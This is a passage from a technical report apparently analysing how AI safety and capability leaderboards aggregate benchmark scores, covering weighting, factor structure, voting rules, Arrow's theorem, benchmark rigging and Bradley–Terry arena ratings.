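The worst-score rule appeals to anyone who thinks a system is only as safe as its weakest part. It needs no weights, but it requires comparable scales, since it treats 70.1 for resisting misleading wording as better than 69.6 for privacy. It also leaves easy tests with no influence on the ranking, because no model in the top 20 has its lowest score on code security, robustness to unusual styles, over-refusal or safety alignment. Gemma4-26B would still come first if its safety alignment score fell from 97.3 to 71.

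### Changing the weights on aiXamine

Claude-4.5 beats GPT-5 on three measures: jailbreak resistance by 8.3 points, privacy by 9.3 and safety alignment by 1.4. GPT-5 leads on the other six by a total of 35.6 points, so it is 16.6 points ahead over all nine. Each additional unit of weight on both jailbreak resistance and privacy reduces that lead by 17.6 points, so the order changes once those two measures count 1.94 times as much as the others. Doubling their weight puts Claude-4.5 ahead by only 0.09 points in the weighted average.

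Deniz and colleagues ran a broader test of how the weights affect the ranking. They wrote six weight profiles, each for a different kind of user, and used each one to rank the 15 models with the highest means. For example, the healthcare profile emphasises hallucination, privacy and safety, while the code assistant profile emphasises code security and resistance to attacks. The table gives the ranks of six of the models.

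| Model | Equal | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderator | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Four models each rank first in at least one profile. GPT-4o drops from first for research to 14th for code assistants, and just over half of the 15 models move more than five places between profiles. Kendall's tau between two profiles averages 0.455, so switching profiles reverses the order of 27% of model pairs on average.

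Deniz and colleagues based the profiles on their own idea of what such users want, so they also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, with every combination of nine non-negative weights equally likely. Eight models came first at least once, and one of the four models with the highest means came first in 82% of the draws. On average, tau between the equal-weight ranking and a ranking from random weights was 0.775, which means about 11% of pairs were reversed.

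Deniz and colleagues conclude that broad tiers are stable and that the order within the top tier depends on the weights. That seems right, but the two values of tau are not directly comparable, because the higher one covers all the evaluated models and the lower one covers only the top 15. The full set includes small models that score badly on most measures, and almost any weights will rank those below the leaders. A developer is most likely to be choosing between models in the top 15.

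### The case for one score

For many developers, the equal-weight ranking works well enough. Someone who chose GPT-5 would have the best model in three of the six profiles. In the other three, GPT-5's weighted score is 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 points below the winner's, which are small losses for someone who has no time to study nine columns. Parnell and Trainor similarly report that in engineering projects, people who disagree about weights often find that they all lead to the same preferred option.

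A single score is also easier to use. A buyer can include it in a purchasing rule, and a developer can quickly see that a model has slipped from 80 to 60. If the weights are equal, an operator can't easily adjust them to favour a particular model. But a single score is less useful to a developer with a firm requirement in one area. A hospital that needs a privacy score of at least 75 can't use GPT-5, which scores 69.4, no matter how well it does in other areas.

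The most interesting argument for a single score is that the measures may all reflect the same underlying quality, in which case the weights would hardly matter. Suppose that twelve benchmarks have equal spreads and that each pair has a correlation of 0.79. The average of the twelve then has a correlation of 0.90 with each benchmark, so even putting all the weight on one would produce a similar ranking. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the average's correlation with each would be only 0.29.

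Capability benchmarks come close to the first case. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations scored on twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, although its scores also came from Artificial Analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a general factor explained 65.6%. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and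 Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Part of this common factor is that newer models are better at everything. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor, and that adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Several factors predicted a model's score on a withheld benchmark slightly better than one factor did, but one factor did better when the prediction methods were based on decision trees. Krakauer reports that the leading component's share on four tests fell from 92% to 64% as reasoning models arrived, but these figures come from eight and four models, too few to establish a trend.

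### Whether safety measures share a factor

The evidence for a main factor is fairly good on the narrow question of how readily a model refuses dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models on 542 biology prompts and found that a component for how often a model refuses accounted for 61% of the variation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that a single factor, about seven times as strong as the next, dominated refusals across types of harm in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts.

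*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five benchmarks. Four of them appear to measure the refusal of harmful requests, but on three of these the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Nearly every model passes nearly every item, so these three benchmarks have little effect on the ranking even though all five are weighted equally.

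The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of 81 models' responses and tried to predict them from the rest. Their best statistical model with a single factor had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 when they used separate factors for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. A model's willingness to reproduce song lyrics, for example, may be a poor guide to its willingness to help with a weapon.

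The case for one factor is weaker still across different kinds of safety measure. On aiXamine, hallucination and code security scores correlate at 0.73, so one number could summarise those two reasonably well. But jailbreak resistance correlates negatively with answering harmless requests (−0.39, 95% interval −0.54 to −0.20), and so does safety alignment, though more weakly (−0.22). Privacy's correlations with the other eight measures average 0.13 in absolute value, and six of the eight are not statistically significant.

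Some other data show a stronger conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates on newly generated prompts. The Qwen 3.5 models, for instance, scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless prompts. Desai and colleagues also found a strong negative relation between scores on the two behaviors, which most clearly needed separate factors of all the pairs of concepts they examined.

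Averaging can cancel out a strong common factor when the measures depend on it in opposite directions. Suppose one measure scores how often a model refuses harmful requests, another scores how often it answers harmless ones, and the two have equal spreads and a correlation of −0.84. The first principal component is the difference between the two scores, which reflects how strict a model is, and it captures 92% of the variation. Their average captures the other 8%. The average is still useful because it shows how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. But models differ much less on this than on strictness, so sampling error can easily change their ranking.

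When safety measures do agree, they may be measuring something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that developers can improve scores on some safety benchmarks just by making models more capable. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

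The choice of benchmarks can also unintentionally determine how much a gain on one behaviour offsets a loss on another. Of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, five reward refusing harmful requests and only one penalises over-refusal. In an equally weighted average, gaining one point on each of the five refusal benchmarks makes up for losing five points on the over-refusal benchmark. A model can therefore raise its overall score by refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless.

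## Voting rules applied to benchmark results

A weighted average requires operators to decide how much a point on one measure is worth in points on another. They can avoid this decision by using only the order of the models on each measure. Each measure is then treated as a voter, and the models are the candidates it ranks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls benchmarks that combine rankings ordinal and those that average numerical scores cardinal. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, is cardinal. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was originally ordinal.

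Converting seconds to minutes, or rescaling a measure to run from 0 to 1, does not change how models rank on it. The min–max rescaling that reversed the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on aiXamine would therefore have no effect on an ordinal ranking. However, an ordinal ranking discards how far apart the models scored.

### Majority, Borda count and mean win rate

Pairwise majority places model A above model B when A beats B on more measures than B beats A. The Borda count gives a model one point for every other model it beats on a measure and adds up the points over all measures. Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on each measure, averaged over all measures.

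Borda count and mean win rate always give the same order when there are no ties. With m models, the one in rank r on some measure beats m − r others there, so it earns m − r Borda points and has a win rate of (m − r)/(m − 1). Over n measures,

mean win rate = Borda count ÷ (n(m − 1)).

Dividing every model's score by the same number can't change the order. When models tie, the result can depend on whether a tie counts as zero, half a point or a full point.

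The five aiXamine models from the earlier table show how the rules differ. Each cell gives the number of measures, out of nine, on which the row model beats the column model, counting a tie as half.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Gemma4-26B | GPT-4o | Claude-4.5 | Borda count | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 22.5 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 | 4 | – | 4 | 6.5 | 6 | 20.5 | 0.57 |
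| Gemma4-26B | 3.5 | 5 | – | 5 | 5.5 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | – | 6 | 15.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude-4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | – | 12.5 | 0.35 |

Majority rule ranks the models in the order GPT-5, Gemma, Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude. A model's Borda count is the sum of its row, so the margin of each win also counts. Gemini loses to Gemma by five measures to four but beats GPT-4o and Claude by wider margins than Gemma does, so it comes second on the Borda count.

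Claude comes last under both rules, although its mean score is the third highest of the five. GPT-4o beats it on six measures, including safety alignment by 0.5 points and resistance to misleading wording by 1.0. Claude's 47-point lead on jailbreak resistance counts for no more than either of those leads. If the size of a score difference on these tests is meaningful, the rankings lose much of that information.

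Voting rules also involve weights, since giving each measure one vote weights them all equally. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) suggest repeating a measure's ranking to give it more weight. On aiXamine, Claude overtakes GPT-5 in the weighted average once jailbreak resistance and privacy count double. Under majority voting with the same weights, GPT-5 still wins by six votes to five, and Claude wins only if those two measures count triple. Near-duplicate benchmarks have the same effect as repeating a ranking, so the five refusal benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed would outvote the one that penalises over-refusal.

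### Cycles in majority results

Majority gave a consistent order when all nine aiXamine measures had a vote, but it can fail when only three of them do.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | Claude-4.5 (98.5) | GPT-5 (90.2) | GPT-4o (51.4) |
| Privacy | GPT-4o (91.1) | Claude-4.5 (78.7) | GPT-5 (69.4) |
| Code security | GPT-5 (79.7) | GPT-4o (73.1) | Claude-4.5 (70.3) |

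Claude beats GPT-5 on jailbreak resistance and privacy. GPT-5 beats GPT-4o on jailbreak resistance and code security. GPT-4o beats Claude on privacy and code security. Each measure ranks the models from best to worst, but no single ranking agrees with all three of these pairwise results. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, in 1785. These three measures were picked to produce a cycle, so they show that one is possible on safety data but aren't evidence that cycles are common.

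Gordienko and colleagues systematically searched for cycles in HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 57 subjects. On the formal logic subject, they compared three models on accuracy, running time and output length, where shorter times and outputs are better.

| Rank | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
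| 2 | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This count makes cycles seem more common than they are, because they tried every set of three measures out of six and looked for a cycle among any three models. With 22 models, this allows up to 30,800 combinations per subject, and a single cycle was enough to count the subject. If three measures ranked three models at random, about one combination in 18 would produce a cycle. An operator who combines accuracy with efficiency can therefore expect a cycle somewhere in a large table. Human votes between pairs of chatbot answers can also form cycles.

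### Third models that reverse a pair

The Borda count can't produce a cycle, because it gives every model a number, but that number depends on which other models are in the comparison. If GPT-4o and Claude, the two lowest-ranked of the five aiXamine models, are removed, Gemma's count becomes 8.5 and Gemini's becomes 8. Gemma moves into second place, although neither its scores nor Gemini's have changed. If ties earn no points, the two have equal counts. Gemini's earlier lead came entirely from beating the two removed models on more measures than Gemma did.

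Gordienko and colleagues found a similar reversal in HELM's results for high school world history. They took the 15 most accurate models and averaged each one's ranks on accuracy, time and length, which is another way to calculate a Borda ranking. Claude 3 Opus was third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than the other 15 models and finished last.

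Llama-2 ran faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude down one place on time and left GPT-3.5 where it was. After the change, Qwen1.5 was third, GPT-3.5 was fourth and Claude was fifth. Adding a model reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so many of these reversals may have been far from the top of the ranking.

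Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that removing a low-ranked model from HELM could change which model ranked first.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule can rank models in a cycle, and how the Borda count ranks two models can depend on a third. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule of this kind has some defect like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which apply to measures and models as follows.

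| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings. | Majority, applied only to tables without cycles |
| Social ordering | The result is always a total order, perhaps with ties. | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | If every measure puts A above B, so does the result. | Alphabetical order |
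| Non-dictatorship | No measure exists whose strict preferences the result always follows. | Ranking by jailbreak resistance alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders A and B. | Borda count, mean win rate |

With three or more models, no rule meets all five conditions. Arrow's version of independence compares tables that have the same models but differ in where a third model ranks. Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks also covers adding a third model.

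The reason is that any rule meeting the other four conditions must have a dictator. The argument assumes there are no ties within a measure. A group of measures is decisive if the rule puts one model above another whenever every measure in the group does, regardless of the remaining measures. By weak Pareto, the group of all measures is decisive. If every decisive group of two or more measures contains a smaller decisive group, then some single measure must be decisive, and that measure is a dictator.

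The first step is to show that a group of measures that prevails on just one pair of models is decisive. A group prevails on A against B if the rule puts A above B when the group does and every other measure puts B above A. Suppose it does, and take a table in which the group ranks the models in the order A, B, C, and every other measure puts B above both A and C. The rule puts A above B because the group prevails on that pair, and B above C because every measure does. The result is a total order, so A must also be above C. The measures outside the group could order A and C either way, and by independence nothing else in the table affects that pair. The group therefore prevails on A against C however the other measures rank them. Similar steps extend this to every other pair, so the group is decisive.

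The next step is to split a decisive group into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the models A, B, C, the other ranks them B, C, A, and any measures outside the group rank them C, A, B, which is the pattern of a Condorcet cycle. Both parts rank B above C, so the rule does too. If the rule ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part against every other measure, so the first part is decisive. Otherwise, C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B must be above A. Only the second part ranks B above A, so the second part is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves one measure.

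### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought comparing it between people made no sense. An equal-weight average of scores on fixed scales uses the size of each gap and avoids the conflict. It can rank the models in any table of scores, it agrees with the measures when they are unanimous, and no single measure decides the order in every case. The order of two models also depends only on their own scores. The theorem is therefore no objection to averaging as such. Averaging does need an argument that a point on one measure is comparable to a point on another. Zhang and Hardt warn that when tasks have very different scales, one task can decide most of the result.

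The theorem also does not apply when the result may be a partial order. Dominance meets every condition except the demand for a total order. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied a closely related case, in which "better than" must be transitive but "tied with" need not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that any rule meeting the remaining conditions has a group of voters, whom he called oligarchs. The rule ranks A above B whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any of them ranks B above A. Dominance has this structure if unranked pairs count as ties. Every measure is then an oligarch and can block a ranking by itself, so Mistral-Small's 0.09-point lead on Sandbagging was enough to stop GPT-4o from dominating it.

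Some economists would instead give up independence. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the condition is unjustifiably strong and that a suitably modified version removes the impossibility. The case for relaxing it is that a rule that satisfies independence cannot use information about how many models rank between two others. If 13 models rank between A and B on privacy, the gap between A and B is probably larger than if they were neighbours.

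The argument is weaker for leaderboards than for elections, because developers decide which models enter. Thirteen models ranked between A and B might all be versions of the same model. They would make the gap between A and B look large on the Borda count, even if the two differed by only half a point on the benchmark.

### Rankings that majority can combine

The remaining option is to drop the unrestricted domain condition. Real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and some patterns never lead to cycles. Gordienko and colleagues examined three such patterns.

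Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each measure's ranking falls steadily on either side of its top model. HELM's results for three OpenAI models on human aging, another MMLU subject, are an example.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7 | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2 | 0.380 | 1.013 |

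From top to bottom, accuracy worsens and time improves at every step, while length is best in the middle. A different model is best on each measure, but GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other two models on two of the three measures, and GPT-3.5 likewise beats GPT-4-1106.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Here the voters are measures, and single-peaked means that the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks them lower the further they are to either side of its top model. Consider the median of the measures' top models. More than half of the measures have their top model at the median or to its right, and all of those rank the median model above any model to its left. The same holds in the other direction, so the median model beats every other model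 by majority. Removing it and repeating the argument gives second place, then third, and so on.

Safety measures might produce single-peaked rankings if models differed mainly in strictness. The strictest model would resist misuse best, the most permissive would be best at answering harmless requests, and a moderate model might do best on a third measure. Measures such as privacy, which have little to do with strictness, would break this pattern. With three models, rankings can be single-peaked only if at least one model is not last on any measure. In the aiXamine cycle, each of the three models is last on one measure, so the rankings are not single-peaked.

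Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks all of one group above all of the other. Measures can differ on which group ranks higher. For example, the measure of resistance to misuse might rank all of one company's strict models above all of another company's permissive ones, and the over-refusal measure might do the reverse. If a company has more than two models, those must also split into two such groups. Majority voting again produces a consistent ranking when the number of measures is odd.

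The third pattern is near-agreement, where any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models. Any disagreements must then be about the same pair, and those two models must be next to each other in every ranking, so no cycle can form.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how often these patterns occur, using 83 sets of HELM models, 42 sets of measures and all 57 subjects. Majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the 198,702 combinations, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Much of this consistency comes from the choice of measures, as the results for sets of three measures show. Four of the six measures were slightly different ways of checking whether an answer was correct, and the other two were time and length.

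| Measures used | Single-peaked (%) | Group-separable (%) | Majority is consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

Two measures of accuracy usually agree and outvote the third measure, so the first two rows provide little evidence about conflicts. The 80.84% in the last row is more relevant to a safety leaderboard, where measures often conflict. Even in that row, majority voting was consistent about twice as often as the rankings were single-peaked, because such patterns guarantee consistency but aren't required for it.

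Most of the model sets had only three to five members, and consistency is harder to achieve in larger sets. For sets of nine models and three measures, majority rule was consistent 80% of the time, compared with 14% for random rankings. With four measures, it was consistent 58% of the time, compared with 0.03%. Real rankings therefore give consistent results far more often than random ones, but a leaderboard with dozens of models would probably still contain a cycle.

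Gordienko and colleagues also used the accuracy and timing results for seven classifiers on 80 data sets from the GSD-front study. Only four data sets fitted one of the patterns. Majority voting still gave a full ranking on 40, and on another 21 a single classifier beat all the others despite a cycle lower down. When there is no single winner, operators can report a shortlist.

The language models in these tests are old, from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, and none of the measures concerns safety. On the safety tables, majority is consistent both for the five aiXamine models on nine measures and for the seven DeepSight models shown earlier. It ranks the DeepSight models in the order GPT-4o, Kimi, Llama, Mistral-Small, Gemma, GLM, InternLM, which differs from the ranking by published means only in swapping the top two models and the bottom two. But random rankings of five models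 by three measures are also consistent two-thirds of the time, so these two small tables are weak evidence that majority is usually consistent on safety measures.

### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how badly a given benchmark will behave. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure this by comparing two properties of a benchmark: how much model rankings differ across its tasks, and how easily its overall ranking changes.

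Their measure of diversity starts by adding up each model's ranks over all n tasks. If the tasks agree, some models have much lower totals than others, and if they disagree, the totals are close together. With m models, diversity is

1 − 12Σ/(n²(m³ − m)),

where Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically. In a Condorcet cycle with three models and three tasks, every model's ranks add up to 6, so Σ is 0 and diversity is 1.

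Sensitivity is the most that a supposedly irrelevant change can alter the overall ranking. For ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top 20% of models by win rate, then looked for the selection of remaining models that would reorder them most when added. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random labels, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. They reported the share of model pairs whose order reversed and the largest change in any one model's rank, as a share of the largest change possible.

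Among the seven cardinal benchmarks, the more diverse ones tended to be more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by reversed pairs and 0.77 when it was measured by the longest move. Among the eleven ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The plots also include artificial benchmarks at the two extremes, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which probably strengthen the relation.

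| Cardinal benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, have almost the same diversity, but the longest move on GLUE is more than twice that on SuperGLUE. Diversity is therefore a better guide to how much of the ranking can change than to how far any one model can move. More than half of the ordinal benchmarks had a longest move of at least 0.5, so adding the right weaker models could move a leading model across half of the top group.

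The result for cardinal benchmarks depends on which changes count as irrelevant. Replacing half of a task's labels halves every gap between models on that task, which affects an average in the same way as halving the task's weight. In Zhang and Hardt's main test, some tasks could keep 1% of their labels or less, which in effect varied the weights by a factor of 100 or more. Someone with reasons for the original weights wouldn't call that change irrelevant. A milder test, in which every task kept at least half of its labels, still reversed 13% of pairs on OpenLLM and moved one of the 100 models by about 45 places.

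The same formula gives a diversity of about 0.71 for the seven DeepSight models and 0.92 for the five aiXamine models. These figures leave out many weaker models that most measures would rank low, so the full tables may be less diverse. They still suggest that safety leaderboards are closer to OpenLLM than to GLUE. An operator could lower the diversity and make the ranking more stable by testing only whether models refuse harmful requests, but the ranking would then cover less of what people mean by safety.

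A ranking's stability also depends on which tests operators count as votes and how they group them. Perlitz and colleagues randomly resampled HELM's 16 scenarios to imitate other equally reasonable choices and found that the top models often changed places. Some scenarios combine several data sets. When each data set counted as a separate vote, neighbouring models near the top switched places in 14% of the resamples, compared with 22% under the original grouping.

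Operators who want a cheaper benchmark may prefer to drop some of the metrics that act as voters. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines a smaller set of metrics as representative if, for every model and every cut-off, such as the top three or the top ten, the share of metrics that place the model above the cut-off is nearly the same as in the full set. If 20 of 100 metrics rank a model first and the allowed error is four percentage points, then between 16% and 24% of the chosen metrics must rank it first. The paper proves that any rule that awards points by rank, including the Borda count, then gives nearly the same scores on the smaller set. The method preserves the full set's balance, including any surplus of refusal tests.

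### How many tasks a developer must train on

Developers can also raise a model's rank by training it on the benchmark's own tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as bribery, with each task as a voter whom a developer can pay to move one candidate up. It proves that finding the cheapest set of bribes is NP-hard under the Borda count, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the problem exactly for real benchmarks.

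One study calculated, for each model, the smallest number of tasks it would have to be trained on to reach first place. The study assumed that training gives the model a perfect score on those tasks and changes nothing else. It used HELM's MMLU results, which cover 22 models and 57 subjects, and public leaderboard results for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult reasoning tasks.

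| Rule | Median tasks needed, MMLU (of 57) | Median tasks needed, BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) | Models that need five tasks or fewer, BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 | 0.98 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | 1.04 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 0.49 |

An invented example shows why the mean and the mean win rate differ so much. Suppose the leader has a mean score of 0.72 across 24 tasks and the developer's model scores 0.40 on every task. To match the leader, the model's total has to rise from 9.6 to 17.28. Each perfect score adds 0.60, so 13 are enough. Now suppose the leader's mean win rate is 0.95 and the developer's model has a win rate of 0.50 on every task. Its total has to rise from 12 to 22.8, and coming first on a task adds at most 0.50, so the model has to come first on at least 22 tasks. It needs more tasks under this rule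 because the win rate for first place is barely above the leader's average, whereas a perfect score is well above the leader's mean score.

Under majority rule, training on half of the tasks is always enough, because the model then at least ties with every rival. The medians of 29 and 12 are the highest possible under that rule.

A median over all models mostly describes mediocre ones, which are far from first place. Developers of models already near the top have more reason to cheat, and for those models the rules rank differently in how well they resist cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 15 of the 4,507 models could reach first place under majority by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under mean win rate, 44 under the mean and 47 under the median score. These figures assume that a model gets a perfect score on every task it trains on, which favours the developer, particularly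 under the mean, where every extra point raises the result. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and make a model worse at other tasks.

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to rig for a typical model, but adding or removing a third model can reverse the order of two others. The rule counts only a model's position on each task, so a huge score is worth no more than first place, which limits what training on that task can gain. Positions also depend on which other models are in the table, so developers can try to change that set instead. In the aiXamine example, Gemma leads Gemini by 8.5 to 8 when the table contains only those two and GPT-5. Adding GPT-4o puts Gemini ahead by 14.5 to 13.5. Gordienko and colleagues held the set of models fixed, so their figures don't cover this kind of gaming.

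The mean has the opposite weakness, because a developer can take first place with large gains on relatively few tasks. On fixed scales, though, adding a model can't reverse the order of two others. Under majority rule, a third model doesn't affect the comparison between two others, and this rule was the hardest to rig for models near the top. But majority rule may fail to produce a ranking. That problem didn't affect first place in these two benchmarks, since each had one model that beat all the others.

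HELM's operators faced the same choice. They first adopted mean win rate because HELM's tests used metrics with different scales. According to Gordienko and colleagues, they switched to the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because win rates depended on the set of models. Stanford CRFM (2025) also used the mean score for its leaderboard of tasks with long inputs, where the metrics again had different scales. Every summarisation score was below 0.18, while multiple-choice scores reached 0.97. Llama 4 Scout had the best summarisation score, but its 0.039 lead over Amazon's Nova Premier counted for little more than half as much in the mean as Nova Premier's 0.07 lead on multiple choice.

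## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings from pairwise votes

The voting rules in the previous section need every measure to rank every model, but an arena can rank models from votes on pairs. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Most users see only a few of the models. The operator pools everyone's votes, fits one number to each model and sorts the models by that number.

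The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shows the models' names only after a vote, and votes between named models don't count towards the ranking. Users write their own prompts and judge the answers by their own criteria, so safety affects the ratings only when voters notice it.

### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

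Chatbot Arena started with the Elo system from chess. Elo converts the gap between two ratings into A's expected score against B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each game, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size that the operator chooses. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

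Because each update starts from the latest ratings, recent games count more than old ones. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a given version of a language model normally stays the same. Suppose models A and B start with equal ratings, A wins the first ten votes and B wins the next ten. With K at 32, A finishes about 130 points below B. With K at 4, the gap is about 4 points.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, uses the same curve but fits all the votes at once. It gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

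P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded votes most probable. The order of the votes has no effect, so the two models with ten wins each get the same strength. Multiplying θ by about 174 converts it to Elo points. Only differences between strengths matter, so the operator has to fix one model's score. Chatbot Arena set Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

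*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Bradley–Terry as more robust than Elo and notes that it provides confidence intervals when its assumptions hold. Arena also values how easily Bradley–Terry can include extra features, such as the style of a response.

Bradley–Terry removes the choice of K but leaves others, such as how to handle ties, which the basic model does not include. Huang and colleagues describe two options that Chatbot Arena has offered: counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, or dropping it. Suppose A has 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties against a reference model, and B has 58 wins and 42 losses against the same model. A ranks above B if the operator drops ties (60% to 58%), but below B if each tie counts as half a win (55% to 58%).

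### Filling in missing comparisons

An arena with 200 models has 19,900 possible pairs, and many of them will have few votes or none. Bradley–Terry needs to estimate only 199 rating differences. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 for each pair. Bradley–Terry multiplies them to get odds of 2.25, which means A would beat C 69% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. This works for any two models connected by a chain of comparisons. A simple win rate would make a model look strong if it had been compared only with weak ones.

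New models can also join quickly. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 11 points, which is enough to place a new model roughly but not to separate it from close rivals. Where voters broadly agree about which answers are better, the ratings should also predict results for untested pairs well, and a single number then loses little information.

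### A cycle that the ratings hide

Multiplying the odds assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If each pair gets the same number of votes, every model wins half of its votes. The fit then gives all three models the same rating and predicts 50% for each pair.

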